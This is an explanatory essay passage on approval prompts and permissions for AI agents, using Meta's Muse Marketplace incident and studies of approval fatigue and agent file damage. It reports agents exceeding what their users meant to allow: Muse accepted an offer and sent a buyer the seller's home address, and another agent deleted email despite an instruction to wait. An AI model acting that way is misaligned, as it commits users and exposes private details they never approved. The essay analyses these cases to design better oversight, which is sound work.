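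The buyer had a bad evening too. He could not reliably tell which messages came from a person, so Robb suggested that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The two men later sorted out the misunderstanding, and the buyer came back and bought something else.

### How one permission covered so much

Muse already had an approval gate. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a separate system called Sentinel, which decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. Summer Yue's agent deleted her email although she had told it to wait. Muse didn't have to disobey an instruction to agree to the sale, because Robb had already given the permission that Sentinel would otherwise have asked him for.

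The permission was for sending messages, but messages can do very different things.

| Message to a buyer | What it does | Can the seller undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it's still available" | Repeats what the listing shows | Yes, with a correction |
| "I'll take your offer" | Commits him to a price | Usually, at the cost of annoying the buyer |
| "Come tonight" | Commits him to being at home | Yes, until the buyer sets out |
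| The pickup address | Tells a stranger where he lives | No |
| "Yep I'm here!" | Makes a claim about him that the software has not checked | Only while the buyer is still waiting |

Software can treat all five as the same tool call, with a recipient and some text, but Robb distinguished them by their consequences. He was happy for Muse to answer questions but considered accepting an offer a separate decision that was still his. Arntz (2026), in *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home*, concludes more generally that an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to share sensitive information or commit its user to a meeting.

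A preview of the template would not have been enough. Meta (2026) had announced an earlier Marketplace feature in March that lets sellers preview and edit AI replies, which draw on the listing's price and pickup location. A preview lets the seller check the wording, but he also needs to know who will receive the address and what the agent will have agreed with that person by then.

Narrower permissions of the usual kind might not have helped either. According to Axios, Muse's users can limit a permission to a task, a service, a transaction or a period of time. Robb could have allowed messages about this one keyboard, on Marketplace only, until midnight, and the address would still have gone out. He needed a limit on what a message could disclose or promise.

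Software can easily enforce part of that limit by holding any outgoing message that contains the address, just as Alice's software looks for Carol's name. Accepting an offer is harder to recognise, because "sure, that works" may or may not be a deal. A developer could provide a separate tool for accepting offers, with the price as a field, and have ordinary code reject any price below the seller's minimum. The agent could still hint at a lower price in a chat message. Arntz suggests the simpler precaution of giving the agent a public meeting place instead of a home address.

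Alice could make Robb's mistake after one afternoon of routine email. Her assistant drafts replies about meeting times, she approves each one, and the prompt includes an "always allow" option. If she selects it, the assistant can send any email without asking her, including a joint message that names Bob to Carol. This standing permission covers emails that nobody has written yet, whereas binding would have tied her approval to one exact text.

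She can withdraw the permission later, but this affects only future messages. Robb has since disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still knows where he lives.

### Why people choose "always"

Robb chose "always allow" when he first connected Muse to Marketplace, and he misjudged how much it allowed. One-time permission was unattractive because it would presumably have meant a prompt for each message, and he had turned to an agent to avoid handling those messages himself. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading, probably does not explain his choice, because he had not yet seen enough of Muse's prompts to tire of them.

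For people who use agents every day, the number of prompts matters more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products, 59 academic papers and 26 security plugins. Fifteen of the products ask the user to approve individual actions while the agent works. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open, and 14 let them write rules. None of the products has a model judge whether each action fits the user's request, although five of the papers propose this.

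Wang and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that people are a more reliable check than models are. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, since companies may also choose prompts because they are cheap to build and leave the responsibility with the user. They also criticise the prompts, because a request to reorganise one part of a program can set off dozens of them and turn users into "OK-button machines". They compare this with browser security warnings, citing a figure that more than 90 per cent of users click through them without reading. People may approve an agent's requests unread more or less often than that.

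An "always allow" button lets users stop approval requests when they are least likely to expect trouble. Suppose Alice has approved forty harmless emails in a row. She decides whether to grant the permission based on those forty, but it will apply to the next email, which may be nothing like them. Wang and colleagues add that such permissions accumulate. Each click widens what the agent may do, and the products have no systematic way to narrow it again.

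For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of AI agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them. "YOLO mode" is a nickname for settings that let an agent run without asking. The researchers traced each report to the model, to the software that runs its tool calls, or to the user who reviews its requests, and many reports had more than one cause. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the surrounding software in 218, and user review in 105. The user review cases included 80 with automatic approval and 31 with uninformative prompts.

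Even a careful user can miss a danger that the approval prompt doesn't show. In one example, an agent asks to run an ordinary command to build a program. One of the program's components is malicious and reads the user's secret login key during the build. The prompt shows only the command, so nobody could tell from it that this would happen. A user who has seen many such prompts has learned that reading them doesn't help.

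Automatic approval was a recurring part of the real failures in these reports. We can't tell from them how often it leads to harm, because they come mostly from people with complaints, and nobody counted the sessions in which it saved time and broke nothing.

When Meta launched Muse, its executives told Axios that asking about every small action can make people approve by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and lets authorised, lower-risk ones proceed. They didn't say how often users approve requests, but that figure would be ambiguous anyway, because someone who approves 95 per cent of requests may be careless or may have a good assistant. The number of bad requests people approve is more useful, and Hossain and colleagues measured this in their experiment on approval screens.

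### A model of when to check

A developer who wants an assistant to ask less often has to decide which questions to keep. Zhou, Roy and colleagues studied this in *When Should Users Check?* (2026), for tasks in which an agent takes many steps and one mistake can spoil everything after it.

The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents for five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking the work only at the end. Checking every step did not appeal either, and one participant said they would "rather do it myself". When something had gone wrong, people mostly looked at the result, read through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the mistake, corrected it, and had the agent redo the affected work. The researchers call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

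The model built on this pattern places checks to minimize the average time for the whole task. Frequent checks add time for confirmation, but if checks are rare, the user has more steps to search when something goes wrong and the agent has more work to repeat.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A task has 12 steps of one minute each, and each step has a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. The user checks after every k steps, which takes her one minute. If she finds a mistake, she spends half a minute per step locating it and one minute correcting it, and the agent then repeats those k steps without error. The expected time in minutes is

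T(k) = (12/k) × [k + 1 + (1 − 0.9ᵏ) × (1 + 1.5k)].

Inside the square brackets, k + 1 is the time for the agent's work plus the check. The chance of at least one mistake in k steps is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and 1 + 1.5k is the time it takes to diagnose, correct and redo the steps. With a check after every three steps, the chance of a mistake is 27.1 per cent and the repair takes 5.5 minutes, so the total is 4 × (3 + 1 + 0.271 × 5.5), or about 22 minutes.

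| Steps between checks | Number of checks | Chance of a mistake before each check | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10% | 27.0 minutes |
| 2 | 6 | 19% | 22.6 minutes |
| 3 | 4 | 27% | 22.0 minutes |
| 4 | 3 | 34% | 22.2 minutes |
| 6 | 2 | 47% | 23.4 minutes |
| 12 | 1 | 72% | 26.6 minutes |

Checking every step is about as slow as checking once at the end, and checking every two to four steps is close to the fastest option. A developer can therefore choose a good interval without knowing the exact error rate.

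The error rate still matters if it changes a lot. Zhou and colleagues cite agents that complete only 30 per cent of ten-step tasks. If the steps are independent, each one succeeds with probability 0.3^(1/10), or about 89 per cent, which is close to the rate in the example. Newer agents do much better. If only one step in a hundred goes wrong, a single check at the end takes 15.2 minutes and a check after every three steps takes 16.7, so on this reasoning better agents need fewer checks.

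To test the model, the researchers had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes in three kinds of task. Each person tried both the model's schedule and a single check at the end. Thirty-nine preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 13.54 per cent less time on average with them. This is good evidence against checking only at the end, but the study did not compare the model's schedule with a simple rule such as "check every three steps".

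### A disclosed name cannot be redone

The model measures a mistake by the time it takes to repair. That suits a spreadsheet, which the agent can make again, but the formula has no repair time to use if the joint message names Bob to Carol without his consent, because the agent can't redo that step. A check also has to come before the message goes out to help Bob, whereas a check at the end of a spreadsheet task is late but still useful.

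One could try to keep the formula by converting the harm into minutes and comparing it with the time a check takes, as in the rule for when to ask Bob a second question. If one message in a thousand is bad and a one-minute check would catch it, the check is worth making when the harm from a bad message exceeds 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. Losing his job would be a far greater harm to Bob than that. Alice's check before the joint message is therefore worthwhile even with a very reliable assistant, although it would not be if we counted only redo time.

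The conversion has a deeper problem, because it weighs Alice's time against a risk to Bob's job. She may take chances with her own time, since she is the one who waits if a spreadsheet comes out wrong. But she has no right to impose even a small risk on Bob to save herself a minute, however the developer weighs the two. The software should therefore require Bob's consent before sending the message, no matter how much time Alice would save without it.

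Zhong and colleagues make a similar division in a file system they built for agents. The agent can change files without asking, because the system can undo the changes and sets them aside until the user accepts them. But the system can ask the user before it allows access to sensitive files. One of the reports they studied involved a leaked credential, which, they note, "cannot be unread". On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with the system as without it, and users had to step in less.

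An assistant that arranges introductions can use the same rule. Searching Alice's contacts and drafting messages happen inside her own account, and she can discard the results. Zhou and colleagues' approach suits these steps well, because if the assistant has picked the wrong Bob from her address book, an early check saves it from writing three useless drafts. But every message that leaves the account needs an approval gate, even if the assistant rarely makes mistakes.

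### Approving the whole introduction at once

Alice can have fewer prompts without giving a standing permission. Soon after she asks for the introduction, the assistant shows her all three texts on one screen, with the recipients and the conditions for sending each one, and she approves them together.

| Message | When the software sends it | What brings it back to Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Consent request to Bob | At once | Any change to the text or the recipient |
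| Consent request to Carol | At once | Any change to the text or the recipient |
| Joint message | When both consents are on record and still valid | Any change to the text or the recipients, a condition or an unclear answer in either reply, or the end date of the plan |

This cuts her prompts from three to one. The closing note can go on the same screen because its wording is fixed. Unlike Robb, Alice has read every message she approves, and her approval ends with this introduction. A developer may have to build the screen, since not every product supports such a plan. Michael and Roesner, for example, found no way to approve actions in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode.

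The introduction still needs five approvals. Alice gives three of them with one click, but the assistant can't combine Bob's and Carol's, because a single email to both would reveal each one's name to the other.

The assistant also cannot assume that Bob and Carol will accept, even if they usually do. Suppose each has accepted nine of the last ten introductions. If their answers are independent, the chance that both would accept this one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. An assistant that did not ask would name someone against their wishes in almost one introduction in five.

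Bob might also offer a standing consent, such as "introduce me to anyone who's hiring". He would then be in Robb's position, because he would be picturing founders he has never heard of, but his permission would also cover the founder whose business partner is married to his manager. The assistant can take his offer as a reason to send him more consent requests, but it should still ask about each founder.

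If Alice approves early, she cannot read the replies before deciding whether to send the joint message. Bob may write, "Yes, if you think it's worth my time," which might make her wonder whether he is only being polite. Carol may agree but mention that her main investor has just pulled out. The software would treat both replies as consent and send the joint message. Alice may also hear elsewhere, for example, that Carol treats her engineers badly. A separate approval prompt would have reminded her that the introduction had not yet been made.

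The text can also go out of date. A joint message that says Carol "is hiring two engineers" may be wrong ten days later, and the fingerprint check will still pass it because the text hasn't changed. Using few facts that can change and giving the plan an early end date both reduce this risk.

Once both people have consented, the software can give Alice back part of what she loses by showing her their replies and waiting three hours before sending the introduction, with a button to cancel. If she does nothing, her earlier approval stands. This helps only if she looks at her phone in that time. If the software sends many such notices, she will learn to ignore them too.

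The saving is also smaller than it first appears. If Bob and Carol each agree half the time, independently, only a quarter of introductions reach the joint message.

| How Alice approves | Average prompts per introduction |
|---|---|
| Each message separately | 2 + 1/4 = 2.25 |
| Both consent requests together, the joint message later | 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 |
| All three together | 1 |

Putting the two consent requests on one screen saves a whole prompt, and Alice loses almost nothing because she has no replies to wait for at that point. Adding the joint message to that screen saves only one more prompt in every four introductions, and it makes her decide before reading the replies. She may as well approve everything at once when introducing two friends who both play chess, but Bob could lose his job, so she should approve the joint message separately, after reading what he and Carol wrote.
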